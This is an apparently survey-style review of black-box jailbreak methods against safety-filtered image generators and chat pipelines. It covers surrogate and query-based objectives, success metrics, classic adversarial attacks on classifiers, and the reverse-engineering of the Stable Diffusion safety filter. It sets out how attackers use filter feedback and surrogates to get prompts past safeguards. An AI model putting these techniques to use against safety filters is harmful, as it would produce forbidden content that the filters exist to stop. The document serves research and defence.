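# Black-Box Jailbreaks of Safety-Filtered Generative Models: Surrogate and End-to-End Objectives

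## How a safety-filtered system works and what an attack can optimise

A safety-filtered pipeline is a generative model together with the filters that check its prompts, its outputs or both. Companies commonly run public image generators and chat assistants this way because a model trained on text and pictures from the open web can produce sexual, violent or otherwise forbidden material, and adding a separate filter is easier than changing the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets forbidden content out of such a system despite its safeguards. Outside attackers usually have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see replies but cannot see the weights or gradients of the model or its filters. Gradients are the derivatives that show how a small change in the input would change the result.

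An attacker in that position still needs some quantity to improve from one attempt to the next. One source is a surrogate model, which the attacker controls and uses in place of the target or one of its filters. Another is a proxy loss, a quantity that is easier to compute than success itself, such as how close two sentences are in a public text encoder. The attacker can also use the end-to-end objective, which is whether a request passes the target pipeline's filters and the forbidden content comes back. The first two are easy to compute, and the attacker can work on them in private. The end-to-end objective directly measures what the attacker wants, but each measurement requires a query to a running service, which may track the number of queries.

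### The pipeline

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, write an image service as three functions. A prompt filter F takes the prompt x and returns 1 if it flags the prompt, meaning that it decides the prompt breaks the rules, and 0 if it does not. A generator G turns the prompt into an image. An output filter H inspects that image and again returns 1 or 0. The user's reply T(x) is then

T(x) = "blocked", if F(x) = 1 or H(G(x)) = 1

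T(x) = G(x), otherwise.

The prompt filter F runs first because checking text takes much less computation than generating an image. The generator G is random, so the same prompt sent twice gives two different images, and the image filter H may block one and pass the other. F is often an ordinary classifier that always gives the same text the same result, which matters when counting attempts. In the language-model pipeline that *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes, an input classifier scores the query, an output classifier scores the response, and the user receives the response only if both scores stay below their thresholds.

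Real services have more layers than the three in the formula. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes language-model policy checks that can refuse a request before it reaches the image model, and a separate monitor that checks all text and images going into the generator and then the finished picture. The policy checks and the input monitoring belong to F, and the check on the finished picture belongs to H. The formula omits safety training inside the generator itself. An attack can therefore pass the filters and still fail because a chat model declines the request or an image model has lost the ability to draw the forbidden content.

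### What counts as success

*JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for a successful attack on an image generator. The filters must let the request through. The image must match the attacker's original request, meaning that its score on some similarity measure exceeds a set threshold. The image must also be of the forbidden kind, meaning that its score on some harmfulness measure exceeds another threshold.

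An output can easily meet one of the second and third conditions without meeting the other. Suppose a service may not draw cats, and a user asks for a cat asleep on a piano. A picture of an empty piano matches much of the request but contains nothing forbidden. A picture of a cat on a beach is forbidden but answers the request poorly. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, also exclude attacks that pass every filter but return a harmless or off-target picture. The request itself must also be forbidden, which test sets do not guarantee. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten "political activities" prompts from a published jailbreak benchmark and found one clear breach of the provider's policy, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule.

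To decide whether an output counts as the forbidden content, researchers use a judge, which is a classifier or a language model (sometimes a person). If x₀ is the original request, x the prompt actually sent and y = G(x) the output, the end-to-end objective is

maximise over x: E[ passed(x, y) · J(y, x₀) ], with passed(x, y) = (1 − F(x)) · (1 − H(y)),

where J is the judge's score and E is the average over the randomness in the system. The product makes success all or nothing with respect to the filters: a perfect cat that H blocks earns zero. Zheng and colleagues build their reward around the same product, with a harmfulness score in the place of J, and they handle similarity separately by restricting which prompts the search can produce. Scoring y against x₀ instead of x is the choice of McKenzie and colleagues, whose judge never sees the altered query. Without that rule an attacker could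 drift to an easier request and collect full marks for a faithful answer to it.

H and J both inspect the output, but H is the service's filter and can block it, while J only scores it for whoever is running or measuring the attack. If H applied exactly the same standard as J, it would block every output that J counted as forbidden, and the objective would be zero for every prompt. In a pipeline with an output filter, an attack therefore succeeds only when H allows an output that J counts as forbidden.

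Two rates summarise results. The bypass rate is the share of attack inputs that the filters let through, whatever the system then generates. The attack success rate, ASR-N, is the share of attacks that pass the filters and yield the forbidden content in at least one of N outputs. The two rates can differ greatly. OpenAI tested one version of its 2.5 image model with prompts written to draw out forbidden images: 77.0% ended in a safe image, 21.9% in a block, and 1.09% in a forbidden image that the safeguards would have missed. If every returned image counts as a pass, the bypass rate was about 78% and the success rate about 1%. The test set was fixed, so neither number measures an attacker who revises a prompt after each reply. On an earlier OpenAI service, GPT-image-2, Li and colleagues tried prompts built with an older attack called MMA-Diffusion. All of the prompts passed the filters, but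 according to one of the study's two judges, none produced a forbidden image on the first output; according to the other, 13.33% did. The percentages they report for that service are all multiples of 1/45, so the sample was probably small, but the bypass rate was still clearly much higher than the success rate.

### Four prompts for a forbidden cat

Suppose an attacker has four candidate prompts for the cat service, with these properties.

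| Prompt | Similarity to the request | Chance of passing F | Chance that a cat then comes back | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.012 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

The fourth column gives the chance that G draws a cat and the output filter H lets the image through. The last column is the product of the two columns before it.

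An attacker who maximises similarity sends A, which is nearly the plain request, and F blocks it 98% of the time. One who maximises the bypass rate sends D, which passes F easily because it contains hardly anything about cats. One who maximises the end-to-end objective sends B, which succeeds about seventeen times as often as A and twenty times as often as D. B does not rank first in any of the three component columns, so an attacker who optimised only one of them would miss it, however accurately they measured that component.

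Combining similarity with the chance of passing F helps, up to a point. Their product is 0.019, 0.40, 0.54 and 0.297 for A, B, C and D, which selects C. C is far better than A or D but less than half as good as B. The product omits the fourth column, the only one that requires running the generator.

### Where the attacker measures, and what

Debates about "surrogate" versus "end-to-end" attacks tend to conflate where the attacker computes the objective (on a surrogate or on the target itself) with what the objective measures (a proxy or the outcome). These two choices can be combined in any way, so there are four possible kinds of attack.

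| | Measures a proxy | Measures the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Computed on a surrogate** | Similarity to the request in a public text encoder | Cats obtained from a copy of the service that the attacker built |
| **Computed on the target** | Share of prompts that the real filters let through | Cats obtained from the real service |

Attacks in the top row are transfer attacks, in which the attacker optimises an input on a surrogate model and then sends it to the target. A transfer attack is zero-query if the attacker sends nothing to the target while building the input. An attacker who prepares ten prompts offline, tries them all on the target and keeps the best one has run a transfer attack, but not a zero-query one. Attacks in the bottom row are query attacks, which use the target's replies as feedback.

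In the top right cell, which people forget, an attacker builds a full copy of the cat service, with a public generator, a home-made cat filter and a judge, and optimises the true outcome on it. Whether this works depends on how closely the copy matches the real service. If the home-made filter is laxer than the real one and passes A half the time, while everything else matches, A succeeds on the copy with probability 0.30 and B with 0.20. The attacker therefore sends A to the real service and gets a cat only 1.2% of the time. The attacker measured the right quantity, but on a copy whose filter was too lax. Prompt D shows a different failure in the bottom left cell, where the attacker uses replies from the real service but optimises the wrong quantity.

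Chouldechova and colleagues draw the same distinction in their formal account of jailbreaking. They define an attack method as taking in a system, a set of prompts and a judge, which are used to build the attack and may each differ from those used in the final test. A published attack can therefore look strong because of a better surrogate, a better objective or an easier test, and a reader cannot tell which from a single success rate.

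Researchers classify these attacks differently. Zheng and colleagues object chiefly to proxy losses, so they divide methods by what the methods measure. Li and colleagues divide them by access, into white-box, query-based and transfer-based attacks. Some methods fit more than one category. For example, a search can combine a pass-or-block reply from the target with a similarity score from a public encoder. Wen and colleagues tabulate nine methods by the feedback they use, which ranges from gradients to a single bit indicating success, with several mixtures in between.

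### What the replies give away

The bottom row of the grid covers very different situations, because services differ in how much they disclose when they refuse.

The systems that reveal the most give the attacker scores. Microsoft offers customers of its Azure OpenAI service annotations that give the risk category (hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm), the severity on a four-step scale from safe to high, and whether the filter acted. Developers need this information to find out why an innocent request failed, but an attacker can use it to tell whether a change brought the prompt closer to passing, even when it is still far from doing so.

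An attacker may also know which component blocked the request. McKenzie and colleagues define three levels of access to a pipeline. With separable access, the attacker can run each component alone. With semi-separable access, every query must go through the whole system, but the attacker can tell which stage stopped it, for example from a fixed refusal message or from how quickly the refusal arrived. With inseparable access, the attacker sees only the overall result. In the cat service, an attacker with semi-separable access would learn that A fails at the prompt filter, while C mostly gets past F and fails later, and so would know to change different things about them. But a refusal from F still hides what H would have done, so the attacker has to deal with the components in order. McKenzie and colleagues advise providers to make all refusals look alike, and to run every stage even after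 an early one has flagged the request, so that response times don't reveal which stage blocked it.

At the next level of feedback, the attacker learns one bit from a failed request, which is that it was blocked. Wen and colleagues write the combined decision of K filters as h(x) = max(h₁(x), …, h_K(x)), where 1 means rejection. Any one filter can block a request, and the combined decision doesn't show which one did. A change that satisfies the prompt filter but makes the picture more explicit can therefore trigger a different filter, and the attacker sees "blocked" both times. When a request passes every filter, the attacker also receives the picture and can score it with a private judge to learn how close it came. Feedback is therefore this scarce only when requests fail, but against a well-defended system they fail most of the time.

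Finally, the attacker may get no feedback at all, as in the zero-query case. All these levels of feedback appeared earlier in work on attacking classifiers. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) separates a black-box attacker, who can query a classifier and see its labels, from a "blind" one with no access to it, and notes that labels contain much less information than the full list of class probabilities. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, defined settings in which the attacker has few queries, sees only part of the output, or sees only the label. The survey *SoK* (2023) sorts attacks on image classifiers along three axes: how fine the feedback is, whether the attacker can query interactively, and how much useful data the attacker already has. The third axis matters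 for generators too, since a good public copy of the target's filter replaces a great many queries.

### Why there is no gradient to follow

With full access to a network, the standard attack is gradient ascent, which computes how the objective changes with each part of the input, adjusts the input slightly to increase the objective, and repeats. Black-box access rules this out because the chain rule needs the derivative of every component between the input and the result, and the service discloses none of them.

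The problem would be hard even with access to the weights. A prompt is a string of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by small amounts. F and H end in a threshold, so the derivative of their decisions is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it is undefined. The generators are mostly diffusion models, which build a picture through a series of denoising steps, and Zheng and colleagues consider it computationally prohibitive to include that whole process and the filters in the loss. These difficulties are the practical reason to use surrogates and proxies. A public text encoder, for example, has known weights and no thresholds, and similarity within it changes smoothly.

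There is another way out, which is to differentiate an average instead of a reply. Let the attacker send prompt B with probability θ and prompt A with probability 1 − θ. The chance of success is 0.20θ + 0.012(1 − θ). That is a straight line in θ with slope 0.188, even though each single reply is just a success or a failure. A standard identity recovers the slope from the replies alone:

d/dθ E[R] = E[ R · d/dθ log p_θ(x) ],

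where R is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and p_θ(x) is the probability of sending x. At θ = 0.5 this amounts to adding 2 for every success with B, subtracting 2 for every success with A, and dividing by the number of queries. No derivative of F, G or H appears anywhere. Methods that train on the target's replies by reinforcement learning often use estimators of this family.

However, the estimate is noisy. In this example, a single query's contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.62, more than three times the slope that the attacker is trying to measure. A hundred queries reduce the error to about 0.06, which is enough to be fairly sure that B beats A, but B is seventeen times as good as A. Comparing A with D, at 0.012 and 0.0099, would take tens of thousands of queries. A proxy that is right most of the time can easily be the better choice when the service limits queries or suspends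 accounts, so any fair comparison of the two approaches has to count queries as well as successes.

### Counting attempts, and trusting the judge

An attacker rarely stops at one try. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Eight attempts raise prompt A's success rate from 1.2% to about 9.2%, and prompt B's from 20% to about 83%. Prompt C succeeds on 9.0% of single attempts. Comparing ASR-8 for A with ASR-1 for C would therefore rank A slightly higher, although C is 7.5 times as likely to work on any given try.

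Independence between attempts is an assumption. It fails if F always gives the same text the same verdict, because resubmitting a flagged prompt then never gets it past F, and only the generator's output can vary. The table covers both cases, with F's verdict drawn either separately for each of the eight attempts or once for all eight.

| Prompt | ASR-1 | ASR-8, F decides afresh each time | ASR-8, F's verdict is fixed |
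|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2% | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| B | 20% | 83% | 49% |
| C | 9.0% | 53% | 51% |
| D | 1.0% | 7.7% | 7.6% |

C overtakes B in the last column. When each prompt produces many outputs, getting past F once matters more than a high yield afterwards, so even which prompt is best depends on N.

Zheng and colleagues report success rates of 12.40%, 30.80% and 43.15% for one attack on one system at N = 1, 4 and 8. If every request had the same 12.4% chance of success, eight independent outputs should give about 65%. The reported 43.15% is lower, presumably because requests differ and some have almost no chance however often the attacker repeats them. An evaluator therefore cannot use the formula to calculate ASR-8 from a published ASR-1, and has to measure it by generating eight outputs per request.

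Published comparisons have made the mistake of allowing one attack more attempts per request than another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own method, which samples a language model under many decoding settings, and 31% for GCG, which optimises a string of text using gradients. Huang and colleagues counted their method as successful on a request if any of 392 responses succeeded, but allowed GCG only one response. With 392 responses, a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model, fifty times each under a highly random decoding setting, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best dedicated jailbreak in an earlier benchmark had scored 88% on that model, though with a somewhat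 different judge. An attack that reports a best-of-N figure ought to beat sending the unaltered request N times, but that baseline is often missing.

The judge also makes errors. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is, on average, TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed exactly half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge mostly counts failures as successes on the first system and mostly misses real successes on the second.

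When successes are rare, false positives can outnumber them. Suppose the cat judge recognises 90% of cats and wrongly sees a cat in 5% of other pictures, and that whatever passes F comes back as a picture. Prompt A, which seldom passes, measures 1.1%, close to its true rate. Prompt D measures 5.8%, nearly six times its true rate, because it returns many harmless pictures, some of which the judge mistakes for cats. An attacker who uses that judge as the reward in a search will be drawn toward prompts like D, and a researcher who scores the results with the same judge will record its errors as successes. The remedy is to score with a second judge that played no part in the search, and to check its error rates separately for each attack and each target.

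## 2016 to 2020: transfer and query attacks on image classifiers

Researchers first compared surrogate models with direct queries on image classifiers, programs that give each picture one label from a fixed list. To make an adversarial example, the attacker adds a small change (a perturbation) to a correctly labeled picture so that the classifier mislabels it but a person still sees the same thing. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a specific wrong label chosen beforehand. These attackers needed no judge because the label itself showed whether the attack had succeeded.

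### Training a copy of the target

Early attacks required either the network's weights or a large labelled collection of pictures like those it had learned from. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, dropped both requirements. Their attacker sees only the label that a remote classifier gives each picture, and uses those labels to train a surrogate, which they call a substitute model:

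1. Collect a few pictures of the right general kind, such as ten examples of each handwritten digit.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a network on the labelled pictures.
4. Make a new picture from each old one, add the new pictures to the set, and return to step 2.

The new picture in step 4 is x + λ · sign(∂F_c/∂x), where F_c is the substitute's score for the label c that the target gave to x, and λ is the size of the step. This step moves x in a direction in which the substitute's answer changes quickly, so the target's label for the new picture helps locate the boundary between categories. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target on random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. The set doubles each round, so 100 starting pictures become 6,400 after six rounds.

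The researchers tested the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on its customers' data. Its digit classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with a substitute that started with 150 standard test pictures, and 78.72% of those made with a substitute that started with 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a trackpad. Substitutes trained with 800 queries gave rates of 96.19% against a digit classifier from Amazon and 88.94% against one from Google. The researchers made 10,000 adversarial examples with each of these two substitutes, so they used less than a tenth of a query per example, whereas a query attack needs new queries for every picture. But the targets were small classifiers that the researchers had set up on their own accounts, and the perturbations changed each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, so the rates don't show how well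 the attack would work on large photo classifiers.

A substitute did not need high accuracy. In a test on traffic signs, a substitute with 60% accuracy produced examples that transferred as well as or better than those from two substitutes with 71%. The substitute's design mattered more than its accuracy. In one comparison by Papernot and colleagues, 76% of examples transferred when the substitute and target had the same design, and 43% to 66% when the designs differed, though they call the effect of design limited. The companion paper *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression could each serve as a substitute for every kind of classifier it studied except decision trees.

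Attacks built on a surrogate could even work better than attacks using the target's own gradients. Some defences flatten a network's output around each training picture, which leaves an attacker no useful gradient there but barely moves the decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist small perturbations, then attacked it with perturbations twice as large. A one-step attack succeeded 10% of the time using the classifier's own gradient and 39% of the time using a surrogate's, because the surrogate still had useful gradients. When they trained the classifier against the larger perturbations, both rates fell to about 1%. A defender who tested only the direct attack would have greatly overestimated the first defence.

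### Why a particular wrong label is harder

All of those successes were untargeted. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tested targeted transfer on large networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Liu, Chen and colleagues took five public networks (three versions of ResNet, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. For each photograph, they chose a target label very different from the correct one. They built adversarial examples with full access to some of the networks and tested them on another of the five.

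| Adversarial examples built on | Untargeted: the other network makes an error | Targeted: the other network gives the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 61–95% | 0–4% |
| Four networks, tested on the fifth | 94–100% | 11–46% |

The targeted examples in the first row always fooled the network that Liu and colleagues had built them on, so the optimisation itself had worked. For the second row, the attacker averages the probabilities from an ensemble of four networks and raises the average for the target label. A change that works on all four is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. The rates of 38% to 46% are for the ResNets, each of which had two close relatives in the ensemble. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had none, and their rates of 24% and 11% are probably better guides to how well the attack would transfer to an unfamiliar target. The perturbations were also fairly large. Smaller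 ones fooled the network they were built for but transferred poorly.

Liu and colleagues also tested their images in a zero-query attack on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose training data, networks and list of labels they did not know. Of the targeted examples built on the ensemble, 76% received labels unrelated to the photograph, but only 18% received a label close to the intended one. For examples built on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged closeness themselves because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's.

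The geometry of the networks partly explains the gap between untargeted and targeted transfer. Liu and colleagues plotted the label each network gives as a photograph is changed along two directions. The region with the correct label was small and had nearly the same outline in all five networks, so a step that left it in one network usually left it in the others. The neighboring labels differed between networks, and no plot contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels. An untargeted attack only has to leave the shared region, while a targeted attack has to reach a region that may be somewhere else in the target network or missing from the directions searched.

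A jailbreak resembles a targeted attack because the end-to-end objective requires a particular kind of content as well as getting past the filter. Getting past a prompt filter only requires changing its output from "flagged" to "not flagged", which prompt D does easily with almost no reference to cats. The analogy is loose, since a prompt that asks for a cat already pushes the generator toward cats, while a targeted attacker has to force a label unrelated to the picture. Still, it gives a reason to expect bypass rates to transfer better than success rates.

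### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who can see the classifier's confidence scores can do without a surrogate. Let f(x) be the score that the attacker wants to raise, such as the log-probability of the target label. Moving the picture x a small distance h in some direction u, then the same distance the opposite way, and comparing the scores gives the slope of f along u. Multiplying the slope by u turns it into a vector:

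g = [f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)] / (2h) · u.

The two queries are at equal distances on opposite sides of x, so the effect of curvature cancels and the remaining error shrinks with h². An example is f = x₁² + 2x₂ at the point (1, 1), with h = 0.1.

| Direction u | f(x + hu) | f(x − hu) | Slope | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.41 | 2.61 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | 3.01 | 3.01 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The mean of the two estimates is (2, 2), which is the true gradient, since the derivatives of f are 2x₁ and 2. Each estimate is wrong alone because it contains only the part of the gradient that lies along its own u, but averaging them gives the full gradient because the two directions cover the plane evenly.

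*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) applied this formula to one pixel value at a time. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimising a function using only its values. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 inputs, and each needs two queries, so a full gradient takes 536,406 queries. An attack may need hundreds of gradient steps. ZOO therefore updates 128 randomly chosen inputs at a time, and for large images it first searches over a coarse 32 by 32 perturbation that it stretches to full size.

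Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with substitute models on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The table gives the better of two substitute attacks and the better of two versions of ZOO in each case.

| | Substitute model | ZOO |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 40.6% | 100% |
| MNIST, targeted | 26.7% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 76.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 11.5% | 97.0% |

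The substitute had the same design as the target, which should have helped it. Both attacks had the same kind of access to the target, but ZOO was allowed far more queries. Training the substitute took at most 4,800 labels in total, and the same substitute was then used for every image. On MNIST, ZOO could use up to 768,000 queries per run on a single digit (3,000 rounds of 128 inputs, with two queries per input). On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, it caused a misclassification for 88.9% of 150 photographs, with a limit of 384,000 queries each. Its one targeted example on that network, changing the label of a bagel to "grand piano", first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries.

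Ilyas and colleagues sharply reduced the number of queries by changing all the pixels at once. Their estimator comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that improves the average score of a cloud of random variations on the current picture. It uses the identity from the cat example, with Gaussian noise around a picture replacing the choice between prompts A and B. When each random change u is paired with its opposite, −u, the estimate reduces to the formula for g above, averaged over random directions u. Each step used 50 noisy copies, or 25 directions in a space with 268,203 dimensions, so each estimate was very rough. But it only had to point slightly uphill, and about 230 steps were enough for the median picture.

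Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with randomly chosen target labels, at three levels of feedback.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The first two rows are based on 1,000 images and the last on 100. Withholding the scores raised the number of queries more than 200-fold but barely lowered the success rate. Ilyas and colleagues cite the price of Clarifai's detector of sexual images, then at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At $2.40 per 1,000, the median attack with full scores would cost about $22 and the median label-only attack about $6,500.

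They also made Google's commercial image-labelling service label a photograph of skiers as "dog", although it returned only a few scores on an unexplained scale. They demonstrated this on only one picture, so it gives no success rate. They compared their 94% and 99% with the 18% that Liu and colleagues got from Clarifai, but their own figures came from attacks on a public network, while Clarifai's was an unknown commercial one. The difference is large enough that queries probably help a great deal, but the two studies cannot show how much.

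### When the service returns only a label

Without scores, f is a step function, like the filters' thresholded decisions, so the formula for g nearly always returns zero. Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score with the share of slightly noisy copies of a picture that the target still gives the desired label. This share is lower for pictures near the edge of the target category, where noise often changes the label. Each value took 50 queries to compute, which accounts for much of the 2.7 million.

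Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients. It starts from a picture that already has the desired wrong label, however little it resembles the original. This can be random noise for an untargeted attack, or any picture of the target category for a targeted one. The attacker then takes a small random step sideways and a small step toward the original, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, the attacker makes them shorter. The picture moves along the boundary between labels until it looks almost exactly like the original.

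The final perturbations were about as small as those from attacks with full access to the network. On Inception-v3, the median squared distance from the original was 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ per pixel value, compared with 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ and 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ for two strong gradient attacks. Brendel and colleagues also ran the attack on Clarifai's models for recognising brands and celebrities. They argued that decision-based attacks, which use only the final label, matter most in practice because deployed systems rarely reveal scores and simple defences stop other attacks. By their account, random elements in the model spoil gradient estimates, and training on adversarial examples from several surrogates blocks most transfer.

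The weakness was the number of queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, considered the Boundary Attack impractical for real-world use on that ground. They traced part of the waste to the discarded steps, since a step that loses the wrong label also tells the attacker which way the boundary lies. HopSkipJump uses both kinds of answer. At a point x on the boundary, the attacker tries B small random steps δu_b and computes

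direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b,

where φ is +1 if the picture still has the wrong label and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose that in the earlier example the attacker sees only whether f is above 3. The point (1, 1) is exactly on that boundary. Steps of 0.1 right, left, up and down give yes, no, yes and no, and the formula gives (0.5, 0.5). The length of the gradient is lost but its direction is correct. At (3, 3) all four answers are yes, the steps cancel, and the estimate is zero. The attacker therefore returns to the boundary before each estimate, by a binary search that keeps halving the line between the altered picture and the original.

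*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump achieved smaller perturbations and higher success rates than the Boundary Attack. It also reports better results for HopSkipJump against several defences on MNIST when all attacks had the same number of queries. Cheng, Le and colleagues took a different approach to the step function in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), replacing it with a real-valued and usually continuous objective that any zeroth-order method can handle. *Sign-OPT* (2019) then reduced the number of queries by finding only whether that objective rises or falls in a given direction, which takes one query.

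Chen, Jordan and Wainwright cite Google's image service, which allowed 1,800 requests a minute, as an example of a query limit. At that rate, the median label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues would take 25 hours, compared with less than seven minutes for the version with full scores. A provider may also treat a long series of nearly identical images as fraud and block the account.

### Using a surrogate to choose the queries

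Random directions waste queries because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the gradient. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) finds better directions by mixing a surrogate's gradient with random directions, then measures the slopes on the target. The attack uses these slopes to update the image, so the surrogate only influences which directions are tested. The paper reports much lower query counts and higher success rates than the best earlier methods.

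A surrogate can be almost useless for direct transfer and still save hundreds of queries a step. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are almost perpendicular, but in 268,203 dimensions even a slightly aligned direction is much more informative than a random one. Suppose the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is 0.05. One measurement along the surrogate's gradient then captures 0.05² = 0.25% of the squared length of the target's gradient. A random direction captures on average 1/268,203 of it, so the attacker would need about 670 random directions to do as well.

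Brunner and colleagues' Biased Boundary Attack (2019) tilts the Boundary Attack's sideways steps toward a surrogate's gradient. According to *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022), they also claimed that their method could use surrogates too weak for direct transfer. The same paper points out that in the method of Cheng, Dong and colleagues, the ideal weight for the surrogate depends on the target's unknown gradient, so the attacker has to estimate the weight during the attack. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright objected that hybrid attacks still depend on some resemblance between surrogate and target, and preferred to attack without a surrogate.

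Hybrid attacks, which combine a surrogate model with queries to the target, have the greatest advantage when queries are scarce. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) used a pretrained surrogate model to guide a label-only attack in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*. Its success rate was about five times that of the methods they compared it with, especially at budgets of 100 and 250 queries.

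### From pictures to prompts

By 2020 most researchers in this area considered transfer attacks unreliable, though they needed far fewer queries to the target model than the more reliable query attacks. Transfer worked well enough when the attacker only needed the classifier to make some error. When the attacker wanted a specific wrong label, the evidence favoured querying the target, with a surrogate to reduce the number of queries if a suitable one existed. This view came mainly from the results on targeted attacks, since untargeted success rates had made transfer look much more effective than it was.

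Chen, Zhang and colleagues also thought that training a substitute for a model as large as Inception-v3 was impractical. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) later made the same point about GPT-3, a large language model that only a handful of companies could imitate. Liu and colleagues had avoided training a substitute by using networks that others had already trained and published, but their method depends on someone having released a model that resembles the target.

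Several assumptions behind these results fail when the input is a text prompt. Every estimator above queries the model at x + hu for a small h, but discrete tokens don't allow small steps. Binary search along the line between two inputs fails for the same reason. The convergence proof for HopSkipJump assumes that the function is smooth near the boundary, and it requires smaller test steps as the input dimension grows.

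These estimators also assume that the same input always gives the same reply, which is not true of an image generator. Suppose that each score in the first worked example carries a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimated slope along (1, 1), whose true value is 4, then has a standard deviation of about 3.5. Dividing by a smaller h magnifies the noise, so with h = 0.01 the standard deviation would be about 35. An attacker has to average many replies, or use larger steps and accept a biased estimate. Noise also affects binary search, because one wrong answer sends it into the wrong half. Later work on generators and chat safeguards had to deal with these problems to adapt zeroth-order estimation and one-bit search.

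The most consequential difference between these attacks and jailbreaks is the limit on the size of the change. An adversarial image has to stay close to the original, which also guarantees that it still shows the same thing. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack even use this distance as their objective, minimising it while keeping the wrong label. The Boundary Attack can therefore start from an image that already has the wrong label, such as a photograph of a dog when the target label is "dog". A jailbreak has no such starting point, because a prompt that already produced the forbidden image would be a finished attack. A jailbreak prompt also does not have to resemble the original request. The attacker can rewrite it completely, which opens far more routes past the filter, but nothing then ensures that the new prompt still describes the forbidden content. To keep it on topic, the attacker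 needs another measure of its meaning, such as similarity in a public text encoder.

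## 2022 and 2023: attacks built on public text encoders and open models

When Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, anyone could download all of its parts: the generator, the text encoder that processes the prompt, and the filter that checks the picture. The encoder came from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP turns a text or a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a photograph of a cat gets an embedding close to that of the words "a cat". Attackers could therefore compare embeddings to test whether a rewritten prompt still meant the same thing, and they seemed to have little reason to query a running service.

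### What the first public filter compared

Stability AI did not document the filter, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its rules from the source code. It is an output filter, applied to the finished picture y. Its measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

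The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The filter compares the picture's CLIP embedding v(y) with 17 fixed vectors c₁, …, c₁₇, each the embedding of a forbidden concept. It returns a black image if any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold tᵢ:

H(y) = 1, if cos(v(y), cᵢ) > tᵢ for at least one i.

Three further vectors stand for especially sensitive subjects. If a picture is close to one of them, the filter lowers the 17 thresholds.

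Stability AI published the vectors but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by computing embeddings for a long list of likely terms and comparing them with the published vectors. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sexual content. The filter had no vector for violence or gore, and it let such images through in their trials.

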